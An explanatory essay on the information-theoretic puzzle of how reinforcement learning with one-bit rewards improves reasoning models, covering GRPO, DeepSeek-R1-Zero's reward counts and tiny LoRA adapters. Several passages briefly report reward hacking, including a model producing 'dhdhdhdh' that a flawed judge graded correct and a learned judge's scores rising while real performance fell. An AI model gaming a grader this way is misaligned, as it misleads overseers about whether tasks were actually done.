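# How reinforcement learning improves reasoning models with so little information

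## How reasoning models are trained, and what a bit measures

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps, often thousands of words long, before giving an answer. Developers produce this behaviour largely through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and each round of training makes the successful attempts more likely. The check returns one verdict per attempt, right or wrong, which is at most one bit of information, while ordinary training on text supplies a correction at every word or word fragment. RL can produce large gains despite this limited feedback. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that when the Chinese company DeepSeek applied RL to a model without first showing it worked examples of reasoning, accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from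 15.6% to 77.9%.

The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) calls the mismatch "profoundly mystifying" and says that strong gains can appear within ten updates, while pretraining would achieve almost nothing in that many. The essay describes itself as speculative and gives no measurements for this comparison, but DeepSeek's figures are enough to raise the question.

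### From raw text to reinforcement learning

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-3 had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000, according to Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The text supplies the actual next token, and training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to make that token more probable and the others less so. This process repeats at each position, through trillions of tokens.

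The stages after pretraining use much less data. For one openly documented model, *Olmo 3* (2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of mid-training (under 2% as much), then another 50 or 100 billion, depending on the model's size, to extend the length of text that the model can handle. *OctoThinker* (2025) acknowledges that mid-training has no agreed definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses the word for any phase between pretraining and the final, narrower stages, typically with a larger share of code, mathematics and instruction-style text mixed into general data. The training method is still next-token prediction, and only the data changes.

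Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is next-token prediction again, but on example answers written by people or other models. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually comes next, and the model just before RL is the base model. Developers vary the order. DeepSeek skipped SFT for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the experimental model in the opening example. For the full DeepSeek-R1, it used SFT on thousands of example conversations, then RL, then more SFT, and then a second round of RL.

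### One update on one problem

In *Lecture 5* of his course on post-training, Lambert gives the example of asking a model for the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. A program extracts the final answer from the model's text, compares it with 77, and returns a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) states the rule formally. Each token is an action, and only the action that ends the text can earn a reward, which is 1 if the text contains a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The average reward therefore equals the probability of a correct final answer.

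Suppose a weak model writes 16 attempts at this problem, the number DeepSeek used per question, and 4 of them end in 77. Each attempt is an episode. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes the group's average reward, 4/16 = 0.25, as the standard of comparison. Subtracting it leaves each correct episode with an "advantage" of +0.75 and each wrong one with −0.25. The weights then move in this direction:

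change in weights ∝ Σᵢ Aᵢ Σₜ ∇ log π(token t of episode i | everything before it)

Here π is the probability that the model gave to a token, ∇ log π is the direction in which to change the weights to make that token more likely, and Aᵢ is the episode's advantage. This update, called a policy gradient, makes every token in the episode more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that GRPO assigns the same value to every token in an episode, so the update doesn't identify the step where a failed solution went wrong. If the model makes a mistake and recovers from it in a correct episode, the update reinforces the mistake too.

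Comparing episodes within the group separates good steps from bad. The 16 advantages sum to zero (4 × 0.75 − 12 × 0.25 = 0), so if all 16 episodes open with the same token, the pushes on that token cancel exactly. Suppose the model re-adds its numbers in 3 of the 4 correct episodes but only 1 of the 12 wrong ones. The net push on re-adding is then roughly 3 × 0.75 − 1 × 0.25 = +2. This is approximate because the surrounding text differs between episodes, so the pushes do not add exactly. With more problems and more episodes, the accidental associations tend to average out and the useful ones accumulate. Each of DeepSeek's updates used 512 episodes, 16 for each of 32 questions.

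The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is 0.43 here, giving +1.73 and −0.58. If only one episode in 16 had succeeded, its advantage would have been +3.87, so the division gives extra weight to rare successes. Lambert describes this as a bias towards problems on which nearly all the answers agree, and notes that a later variant only subtracts the mean. In both versions, if all 16 episodes succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes no reward-driven gradient.

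*DeepSeekMath* writes SFT and GRPO as the same gradient formula with different coefficients. The coefficient is 1 for every token of every example in SFT, and depends on the reward in GRPO. SFT can also train on text from any source, while GRPO trains on text the model itself generated.

### One attempt or many

Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts does. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, pass@1 is 0.1. If attempts are independent, pass@k is 1 − 0.9ᵏ, which is 65% for ten attempts and 99.997% for a hundred.

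Researchers do not know the true pass rate, so they draw n attempts, count the c correct ones and use the estimate that Lambert gives:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the share of k-sized selections that contain no correct attempt. For the 16 episodes above, pass@4 is 1 − 495/1,820, or 73%.

Two very different models can have the same average score. If one model solves each problem in a test on a tenth of its attempts, and another solves a tenth of the problems every time and the rest never, both have a pass@1 of 10%. Given a hundred attempts per problem, the first solves nearly all the problems, while the second still solves only 10%. RL can learn from far more problems with the first model, because each one yields an occasional success to reinforce.

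### Surprise, entropy and divergence

In information theory, the less probable an event is, the more an observer learns when it happens. An event of probability p gives −log₂ p bits of information, called its surprise. Next-token training minimises the surprise of the true next token. If the model gave that token a probability of one quarter, its loss at that position is 2 bits.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the average surprise over both possibilities is the entropy:

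H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p)

| Pass rate p | Surprise of a success (bits) | Surprise of a failure (bits) | Entropy H(p) (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 0.001 | 9.97 | 0.0014 | 0.011 |

When a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a success carries about ten bits but each failure carries almost none, so it takes about 88 attempts on average to gather one bit. At that pass rate, 98% of GRPO's 16-episode groups contain no success and so produce no reward signal. Lambert lists seven published training recipes that keep only problems with a pass rate of about 20% to 80%, a range in which each verdict carries at least 0.72 bits on average.

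Measuring how far training has moved a model calls for a comparison of two sets of probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of P from Q is

D(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

KL divergence is the average, over outputs x drawn from P, of the logarithm of how many times likelier x is under P than under Q. Let Q be the model before training and P the model after. If training lifts the pass rate on one problem from 10% to 50%, the divergence between the two models' pass/fail verdicts is 0.74 bits. Swapping P and Q gives 0.53 bits, so KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. Lifting the pass rate from 10% to 100% gives a divergence of 3.32 bits, the same as the surprise of a success in the table. For that improvement, 3.32 bits is also the smallest possible divergence over whole texts, and discarding the old model's wrong attempts achieves it. If training also changes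 the model's style or vocabulary, the divergence over whole texts is larger.

*DeepSeekMath* includes a KL penalty in its training objective to keep the model close to a reference copy. Training for DeepSeek-R1-Zero used the penalty with a very small weight. Lambert reports that RL on single-turn mathematics now usually omits it, while some long agentic runs have brought it back for stability.

KL divergence measures change in a model's outputs. To limit change in the weights themselves, researchers often use a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter. As Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* describes, each weight matrix W stays frozen, and the model uses W′ = W + γBA in its place, where γ is a fixed scale and B and A are two thin matrices that training can change. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is initially identical to the original. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16.8 million numbers,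 while its smallest possible adapter ("rank 1") has one column and one row of 4,096 each, or 8,192 numbers. Rank-1 adapters for all the matrices of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, total about 3 million numbers.

### Four quantities to keep apart

People often conflate four quantities when they argue about RL's efficiency: the bits available in the training signal, the bits that end up in the weights, the bits a behaviour requires, and the total compute used in training.

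The number of bits a training signal offers is an upper limit on what a model can learn from it, and Oxford AIGI warns that the model may extract less. It puts this limit at roughly 3 bits per token for most of pretraining and no more than 1 bit per episode in pass-or-fail RL, where an episode can run beyond 10,000 tokens. A reward recorded as a 32-bit number could in principle carry 32 bits, but Oxford AIGI doubts that a model could use more than a few of them.

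The capacity of a model's weights is a poor guide to how much information training has stored in them. Thinking Machines trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each, which makes 320,000 verdicts and at most 320,000 bits. Even the rank-1 adapter, with 3 million parameters, had more than enough capacity for them. Full training may change billions of weights using the same verdicts. But someone who had the starting weights, problems, training code and random seeds would need only the list of verdicts to regenerate every attempt and reconstruct the final model. The rewards therefore cannot have contributed more information than that list contains, however many weights changed.

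The number of bits needed to teach a behaviour depends on the starting point. Telling a pianist which of the thousand pieces in her repertoire to play takes about ten bits, but teaching her one of those pieces from nothing takes far more. Much of the argument in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* depends on this difference. The paper argues that RL can succeed when the target is a few bits away from the base model, but could never teach a language from scratch. On this account, mid-training helps by raising the pass rate enough for verdicts to carry information and by shortening the remaining distance. The argument's weak point is that nobody can measure this distance directly. The 3.32 bits in the example above describe one problem, and a habit such as checking one's work might fix thousands of problems or only a handful.

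RL takes a lot of compute. The model must generate its attempts one token at a time, which uses hardware less efficiently than reading existing text does. Lambert reports that Olmo 3's RL used 5 to 14 times as much compute to generate attempts as to learn from them. In this debate, "inefficient" usually means offering few bits per unit of compute. RL is inefficient in that sense, but a developer with a large budget can tolerate it. Whether RL can produce a given skill at all depends instead on how the bits offered over a whole run compare with the bits the skill still requires.

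## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: counting the bits behind a large gain

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the standard case in this debate because DeepSeek applied RL directly to a base model and published enough detail for outsiders to count the rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the run had 10,400 updates and took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs. DeepSeek estimates the cost at $202,000, assuming $2 per GPU-hour.

The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. It had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. Some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek did not deliberately add machine-generated text. DeepSeek also acknowledges that the mathematics and code in this data had exposed the model to a great deal of worked reasoning. So the claim that R1-Zero learned to reason without examples is true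 only of the RL stage.

### The reward and the result

During RL, a fixed prompt instructed the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. Two automatic rules set the reward. The accuracy rule compared a mathematical answer with a reference answer, or ran a program against test cases. The format rule checked for the tags. DeepSeek added the two scores with equal weight, and neither rule assessed whether the reasoning was sound. DeepSeek avoided using a second neural network as a judge because it had observed that models learn to exploit such judges during large RL runs.

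The rise from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024 took the model from about five correct answers to about 23 in one pass through the 30 problems. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised the score to 86.7%. The improvement was greatest on hard problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty, accuracy on the easiest three levels soon reached 90–95% and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest level climbed from about 55% to 90%.

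Leaked test questions could have inflated the AIME score. The base model's training data runs to July 2024, months after that year's AIME, and DeepSeek concedes that its filter for test questions cannot catch paraphrases. A better check is the 2024 Chinese national high-school olympiad, held after the data ends. *DeepSeek-R1* reports 88.1% on that contest for R1-Zero and 43.2% for DeepSeek-V3, the instruction-tuned model built from the same base. R1-Zero was not trained from DeepSeek-V3, so the difference does not measure the effect of RL exactly, but leakage is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

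The model's answers also grew longer throughout the run, reaching thousands of tokens. DeepSeek counted words that suggest reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "however", and found five to seven times as many as at the start. The word "wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and surged after step 8,000. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and it reports that this made both accuracy and length jump. Part of the gain therefore came from the developers' decision to let the model write more, which was not part of the reward.

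### Five million verdicts

John Schulman counted the run's rewards in *LoRA Without Regret*, his article for Thinking Machines. Each of the 10,400 updates used 32 questions, and the model attempted each question 16 times:

10,400 × 32 × 16 = 5,324,800 episodes

At one bit per episode, the rewards provided at most 5.3 million bits (666 kilobytes), or about 7.5 bits per second of training on 512 GPUs. The base model's pretraining text, at roughly 3 bits per token, contained about 44 trillion bits, more than 8 million times as much. The rewards provided no more information than 1.8 million tokens of ordinary text, about the length of a dozen novels. Schulman predicted from this that a small LoRA adapter could reproduce the run, since even a low-rank adapter has more than 5.3 million trainable parameters.

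The one-bit figure leaves out the format rule. If each rule scores 0 or 1, their sum can be 0, 1 or 2, which raises the limit to 1.58 bits per episode and 8.4 million bits for the run. The format rule probably added very little information once the model had learned to write the tags.

The number of different questions the model saw is less clear. DeepSeek says the run went through its questions 1.6 times, which implies about 208,000 questions, but its list of RL data has only about 80,000 reasoning questions. The model received 5.3 million verdicts in either case, or about 26 per question using the first figure and 67 using the second.

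### From the cake to the straw

The argument that RL offers little information is older than reasoning models. Synced (2019), a technology news site, traces its best-known version to a 2016 conference talk by Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook. LeCun compared intelligence to a cake, with learning from unlabelled data as the cake itself, learning from labelled examples as the icing, and RL as the cherry on top. In later slides, LeCun (2017) estimated that predicting missing parts of the input, such as future frames of a video, gave millions of bits per sample, while labels gave between 10 and 10,000 bits and RL gave "a few bits for some samples". He also warned that the millions of bits were unreliable.

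In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do backflips using about 900 human comparisons. In each, a person watched two short clips and chose the one closer to a backflip, which gave at most one bit of information. The robot practised far more than 900 times, with rewards from a second model that had learned from the comparisons to predict which movements people would prefer. So the 900 bits measure only what people had to tell the system about the goal, while the robot learned how to move its body from the simulator.

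Reasoning models made the question pressing again in the autumn of 2025. Schulman's article was circulating by the start of October, and an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord for Oxford AIGI followed on 9 October. Later that month, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel interviewed Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, who described RL as "sucking supervision through a straw". Karpathy repeated Schulman's point that a long attempt receives only a single number. He also complained that training rewards every token of a successful attempt alike, including wrong turns, which he called noise. He still thought RL was better than imitation alone, because a model can improve without an expert's solutions to copy and may find solutions that no person would.

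Schulman saw the small number of bits as good news because it meant that developers could train cheaply with small adapters, while Karpathy took it as a reason to look for better methods.

### Bits per token

Ord compared the information available from each token a model processes in the two kinds of training. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits if all tokens are equally likely. Accounting for how common each token is reduces this to about 11 bits. The context makes the next token more predictable still, which leaves the 3 bits per token used above.

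Ord based his estimate for RL on the length of an episode. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem in its first version and about 23,000 in the version of May 2025. A verdict carries at most one bit, so an episode of 10,000 tokens, taken as a round figure, gives at most 0.0001 bits per token. Agentic tasks such as software engineering take many more tokens. METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, allowed OpenAI's o3 model 16 million tokens per task, input and output combined. Ord guessed that about 1 million of these would be output, which gives at most 0.000001 bits per token. Pretraining's advantage per token is then about 30,000 to one for long mathematics problems and 3 million to one for long agentic tasks.

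The length limits in DeepSeek's run allow a rough check of the first figure. If every attempt had run to the limit, the model would have generated about 211 billion tokens (1.4% of its pretraining text), and the ceiling would be 0.000025 bits per token. Real attempts were shorter, so the true ceiling was higher. Ord's figure of 0.0001 is plausible for the later part of the run, when answers were long, but too low for the beginning.

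Ord's figure for pretraining is less secure. He checked it against the size of GPT-4, assuming about a trillion weights, 30 trillion bits of storage and 10 trillion tokens of training text, which again comes to 3 bits per token. But in the Karpathy interview, Patel made the same calculation for the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3, which trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and got 0.07 bits per token. A model of that size has no room to store 3 bits from each of those tokens. Much of the information in a token is not worth storing anyway. If a web page says that Bob's favourite colour is green, the model may fail to predict the word "green", but it learns nothing from it about colours or about other people called Bob. LeCun's warning about unreliable bits also applies here.

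If pretraining can store at most 0.07 bits per token in the weights, its advantage over RL on long mathematics problems falls from a factor of about 30,000 to about 700. The gap is still large, and the figure for RL remains an upper bound.

Ord warned that his figures were ceilings and that some bits are more useful than others. Knowing whether an attempt succeeded nearly always helps with the task, whereas the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board almost never does. He concluded that the argument might "carry a lot less weight" than it first seems to. But he also pointed out that, to close the gap for long agentic tasks, pretraining would have to leave less than one bit in the model per million tokens, or per 100,000 weights, which is hard to believe of models that know as much as these do. He guessed that RL gets its results by building deep ability in a narrow range of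 tasks.

### Why the pass rate matters

Dividing one bit by the length of an episode assumes that the verdict provides a full bit. Patel has argued separately that it provides far less for most of a model's development. In his formula, the bits gained per unit of computation equal the samples per unit of computation multiplied by the bits per sample. Long episodes reduce the samples per unit of computation, and a low pass rate reduces the bits per sample.

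Suppose a model must complete the phrase "The sky is" with one token, and gives the correct token probability p. Next-token training reveals the correct token, which provides −log₂ p bits. In RL, the model guesses a token and learns only whether it was right, which on average provides H(p) bits, the entropy from the previous section.

| Chance of a correct guess | Bits from seeing the answer | Average bits from a verdict | Verdicts needed to equal one answer |
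|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.00018 | 92,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.011 | 870 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 0.47 | 7 |
| 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |

An untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens starts in the first row. When it guesses correctly, the verdict provides 16.6 bits, the same as seeing the answer would, since both single out one token from 100,000. But this happens only once in 100,000 attempts, so successes contribute 0.000166 bits per attempt on average. Failures contribute another 0.000014, because each rules out only one token.

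Patel added that a chart with a linear scale makes RL look better than it is. Scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computation used to train it, suggest that each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes about as much computation as the one before. Going from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 takes four such improvements, and each verdict provides less than half a bit throughout. RL provides about as much information per sample as next-token training only after that point.

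The formulas go wrong at high pass rates. At p = 0.9, they give 0.15 bits for seeing the answer and 0.47 bits for the verdict of "right" or "wrong". The verdict can't carry more information than the answer, because anyone who has the answer can work out whether the guess was right. The error comes from comparing −log₂ p, the surprise of one particular outcome, with H(p), an average over both outcomes. If both are averages, the answer always carries at least as much information as the verdict, and the two are equal when there are only two possible answers. The correction hardly affects the top of the table. With 100,000 equally likely tokens, the average for seeing the answer is still 16.6 bits.

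A small experiment supports the low end of the comparison. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* describes 60 training runs in which a model had to memorise a random number between 1 and N. The predicted number of episodes was small and roughly constant, whatever the size of N, for a model shown the number, but proportional to N for a model told only "right" or "wrong". The blog post reports that the results matched this prediction.

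Even one bit per guess can be a lot of information. A person looking for a number between 1 and 1,000 needs about 500 guesses on average if the only replies are "right" and "wrong". If the replies are "too high" and "too low", about ten guesses are enough, because each one can halve the remaining range. Either kind of reply can provide at most one bit, but only "too high" and "too low" come close to providing that much.

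Karpathy saw the low end in practice in an early OpenAI project, which he described to Patel. The project tried to train an agent to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. Starting without a language model, the agent pressed keys and clicked more or less at random, and rewards were too rare for it to learn. Karpathy now thinks the project came years too early and that developers had to build language models first.

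R1-Zero started from a much better position than an untrained model. At a pass rate of 15.6%, the base model's average on AIME, a verdict carries 0.62 bits and about 93% of 16-attempt groups contain at least one success. These figures are only a guide, because the training questions differed from AIME's and varied in difficulty. They probably overstate the information, since an average of 15.6% can include many questions that the model never solves. But a model whose pass rate stayed at 1 in 100,000 would have produced only about 53 successes and 960 bits over the whole run. Pretraining had already raised the pass rate enough for verdicts to be informative. DeepSeek gives a similar explanation, that the base model could generate plausible solutions and RL could then pick out the good ones.

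### Where one bit per episode falls short

Developers can raise the limit on bits per attempt by grading more finely. If a program is run on ten tests and the reward is the number it passes, there are 11 possible scores, which can carry up to about 3.5 bits. Scoring each step of a solution could give more, but a reliable grader is hard to find. Checking a final answer is a simple comparison, while judging a half-finished proof usually takes another language model, and RL tends to teach the model being trained to exploit that grader's mistakes.

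A score from a flawed judge may contain many bits, but some of them reflect the judge's flaws. Karpathy described a case to Patel in which a model in training suddenly began to earn perfect scores in mathematics. Its solutions started sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which the judge rated as correct. DeepSeek had a milder version of this problem when it used a learned judge of helpfulness to train the later DeepSeek-R1. The judge's scores kept rising while the model's performance on programming contests fell, so DeepSeek limited rewards of this kind to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second RL stage.

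The count also leaves out the information people put into the run before the first verdict. For the data in *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek chose mathematics problems ranging from regional contests to international olympiads and left out proofs because it could not check them reliably. It also collected programming problems with hidden tests and software bugs from real projects. Based on the average lengths DeepSeek gives, the text of the mathematics, science and logic questions comes to about 13 million tokens. At 3 bits per token, that is 39 million bits, seven times the ceiling for the verdicts.

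The model does not absorb all of this, because GRPO trains it on its own answers and never on predicting the questions. But the questions determine which situations it practises. If the problems had all been too easy or too hard, the model would have received the same number of verdicts and learned very little. DeepSeek also tried its methods on a smaller model first, and decided during the main run when to allow longer answers. Choices like these take few bits to write down, since ten bits are enough to pick the best of a thousand settings, but their effect on the result can be disproportionately large.

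A deeper objection is that information theory ignores how much computation it takes to reach a conclusion. The answer to a mathematics problem follows from the question, so someone who could calculate without limit would already know whether an answer was correct and would gain no bits from being told. The same applies to Go, where Ord cites DeepMind's programs as classic successes of RL. The rules fit on a page and determine who has won any finished game, so a player with unlimited time could work out perfect play from them alone. Real players and programs have limited time and must practise to turn the rules into skill.

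Something similar happens in R1-Zero's training. DeepSeek's list of RL data includes 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options each. Learning the correct option gives at most 3 bits, so the answers to all 22,000 questions contain at most 66,000 bits. The model made about 26 attempts per question, or more if the smaller estimate of the number of questions is right. Anyone with the answers, the starting weights, the training code and the random seeds could calculate every verdict on these attempts. So the verdicts on one question give at most 3 bits of outside information in total, however many attempts the model makes.

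For these questions, the true limit is therefore well below one bit per episode, which seems to make the gain even harder to explain. But the extra attempts are still useful because they show which of the model's own lines of reasoning lead to the correct option. Someone could in principle have calculated this in advance from the weights and the answers, but the only practical way to find out is to run the model, which took much of the training run's computing time.

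### What the rewards could and could not have taught

A model cannot work out some facts by calculation, such as which animal English speakers call a dog or where a particular politician was born. It has to get them from outside, so the ceiling of 5.3 million bits limits how many of them a run like R1-Zero's could teach. Such a run could not teach a language from scratch. Spread over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 5.3 million bits is 53 bits per token, which would have to cover the token's meaning, its grammar and every common phrase in which it appears. A model with random weights would also collect only a tiny fraction of those bits, because its pass rate would start close to zero.

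DeepSeek's test results fit this division, though the comparison is rough. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek-V3 scored 24.9% and R1-Zero 30.3% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. On AIME, they scored 39.2% and 77.9%. R1-Zero thus scored about 5 points higher in factual recall and almost 39 points higher in mathematics. Longer reasoning may account for some of the 5 points by helping R1-Zero retrieve facts already stored in its weights. DeepSeek-V3 had also gone through its own fine-tuning and RL, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of R1-Zero's training.

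The ceiling is much less restrictive for general habits of reasoning. A one-page description of how to check a result, or when to give up on one method and try another, contains about 2,000 bits at 3 bits per token. R1-Zero's verdicts could in principle have conveyed hundreds of such pages, even if most of the 5.3 million bits were wasted. More simply, they could also have made the model more likely to use methods it had already learned in pretraining, which would fit within the same limit.

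## Thirteen trained parameters: how small an update can be

The 5.3 million verdicts in R1-Zero's training limit how much information its rewards could have supplied, but the improvement may have needed less. Researchers can test this by restricting what training may change in the model and measuring how much of the gain remains. If a few dozen numbers can store the result of a training run, the run cannot have added much information to the model.

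### Rank-1 adapters and full fine-tuning

Schulman and his colleagues at Thinking Machines made this comparison with the smallest possible LoRA adapters. They used RL to train the Llama-3.1-8B base model on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They chose Llama because Qwen's pretraining data is known to improve math performance, which makes it harder to tell what a Qwen model learns during RL.

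They tested each adapter size at a range of learning rates, which control how far each update moves the weights. The range mattered because adapters did best at about ten times the rate that suits full fine-tuning. At its best rate, the rank-1 adapter reached the same peak accuracy as training all 8 billion weights, within the noise of RL. Earlier research found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, which would give the adapter room for about 6 million bits, almost 20 times the 320,000 that the verdicts on MATH could supply.

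A larger experiment used Qwen3-8B-Base and DeepMath, a bigger and generally harder set of problems, with attempts limited to 8,192 tokens. The learning curves and the AIME 2024 and 2025 results were almost identical for full fine-tuning and for adapters of different sizes. With both methods, the answers grew longer as the models began to backtrack and check their work. Small adapters can also make RL very cheap. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) mentions a project, TINA, that improved the reasoning of a model with 1.5 billion weights for about $9.

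Thinking Machines had expected this result, and its article gives a short proof of the limit on bits per episode. The update from one episode is G = S × A, where S is the direction that makes the episode's text more likely and A is the advantage. S depends only on the model and the text it wrote, so anything the update reveals about the reward rule R must come through A:

I(G; R | history) ≤ H(A)

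The left side is the information that the update gives about the reward rule, given everything earlier in training. The right side is the entropy of the advantage, which is at most log₂ B bits if the advantage can take B values. The model's size does not appear in the formula. The proof covers only policy gradients. Thinking Machines notes that a method that also trained the model to predict its environment could extract much more information from each episode.

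Rank 1 has not always matched full fine-tuning. In *RL Learning with LoRA*, the pseudonymous researcher kalomaze found that it came close when a Qwen model with 4 billion weights learned to keep an alphabetical list of names over several turns. When the same model learned to put shuffled sentences back in order, ranks 1 and 4 were clearly behind higher ranks after 100 steps. The gaps were wider on long mathematics problems, with a 7-billion-weight model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. These runs did not search for the best learning rate at each rank, and the rank-1 curve for the sentence task was still rising at the end. The small adapters may therefore have been learning more slowly, rather than lacking the capacity to reach the same result.

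### How TinyLoRA works

Even at rank 1, its minimum, LoRA trains about 3 million parameters for Llama-3.1-8B. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) removes this limit with TinyLoRA, which builds its update from the frozen model's weights.

The method begins with a singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix into simpler parts. A weight matrix W turns one list of numbers into another. The decomposition writes W as UΣVᵀ, where V holds a set of input directions, U holds the matching output directions, and Σ holds the strength of the connection between each pair. TinyLoRA takes the two strongest connections and freezes them.

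An earlier method, LoRA-XS, trains a small matrix R between these frozen parts:

W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ

With two connections, R has two rows and two columns. Its four numbers can strengthen or weaken a connection, or send an input direction to the other output direction. TinyLoRA goes further by building R from random 2 × 2 matrices P₁ to Pᵤ, which never change after the start of training:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

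Training adjusts only the list of multipliers v. If every v is zero, the model is the original one.

Finally, several weight matrices share the same v. In the 7-billion-weight Qwen model, TinyLoRA adapts 196 matrices, seven in each of 28 layers. The total of 13 parameters matches one multiplier for each group of 16 matrices (196/16 = 12.25, rounded up). Each multiplier then changes up to 16 matrices at once, along directions that the frozen weights and the random matrices determined in advance. Adjusting one multiplier can change millions of weights, so an update with few trained parameters can still change many weights.

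Stored at 16 bits each, 13 parameters take up 208 bits, or 26 bytes.

### What 13 parameters achieved

Morris and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, on GSM8K. The model went through 7,500 problems three times, making four attempts at each problem per pass, and received 90,000 right-or-wrong grades in total. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91% with 13 trained parameters and to 95% with 120. Training a single parameter added about 4 points.

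The verdicts could have supplied up to 90,000 bits, more than 400 times what the 13-parameter adapter could hold. So one bit per attempt was far more information than the stored improvement required for this task.

SFT did much worse with so few parameters, reaching 83% with 13 and 84% with 120, and it worked best with at least a million. Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to a cleaner signal from rewards. But the comparison also changes the source of the text, because their SFT runs used answers that the model had not written. They acknowledge that training on the model's own outputs might behave differently.

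They also trained on 8,523 harder problems and tested the result on six benchmarks. The table gives some of the scores they list for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in per cent:

| Trained parameters | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
| 100,352 | 92.8 | 78.0 | 16.7 | 54.6 |
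| 7.6 billion (all) | 91.7 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 |

On these averages, 13 parameters achieve 66% of the gain from full fine-tuning, and 196 achieve 87%.

In the table's first row, the untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K, but it scored 76% in the first experiment. Training 13 parameters therefore appears to add 3.6 points in one case and 15 in the other. The table's figures for no training and full training come from an earlier project, SimpleRL-Zoo, whose prompts and scoring may have differed. If different test conditions can change the untrained model's score by 12 points, part of the 15-point gain may come from learning to present answers in the form the test expects.

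The borrowed figures may also be mislabeled. *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) describes SimpleRL-Zoo as a project that applied RL to base models, but the table labels the project's scores as those of the instruction-tuned model. If the label is wrong, the rise from 40.3% to 50.1% includes any gain from Qwen's own instruction tuning.

Kulkarni and colleagues' own experiments make this more likely. On MATH-500, ordinary LoRA adapters with tens of millions of parameters raised the base model's score by 28.5 points but the instruction-tuned model's by only 2.9, so it is hard to see how 13 parameters could have added 10 points to the instruction-tuned model's score. The finding that extra parameters bring small returns is better supported, because the rise from 50.1% to 54.6% between 13 and 100,352 parameters doesn't depend on the borrowed figures.

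### Differences between models

Morris and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5-Instruct models needed fewer trained parameters to come within 5% of their best performance. They suggest that models with a trillion weights might be trainable for many tasks with only a handful of parameters, but this is an extrapolation from much smaller models.

Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. When the researchers trained 100 parameters in the 3-billion-weight versions, Qwen averaged 74% on GSM8K and Llama reached 60%. They suggest the gap may come from differences in architecture or pretraining, such as Qwen having already seen similar problems.

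Kulkarni and colleagues tested a slightly simplified TinyLoRA on ten models and got more modest results. On the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, training 4 parameters with GRPO added 6.9 points on MATH-500, and training 256 added 16.9, which is 59% of the gain from the full-size LoRA adapter. On Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, training up to 4 parameters with GRPO added at most 1.9 points. The tests limited answers to 1,024 tokens, which may have held back models that benefit from longer reasoning.

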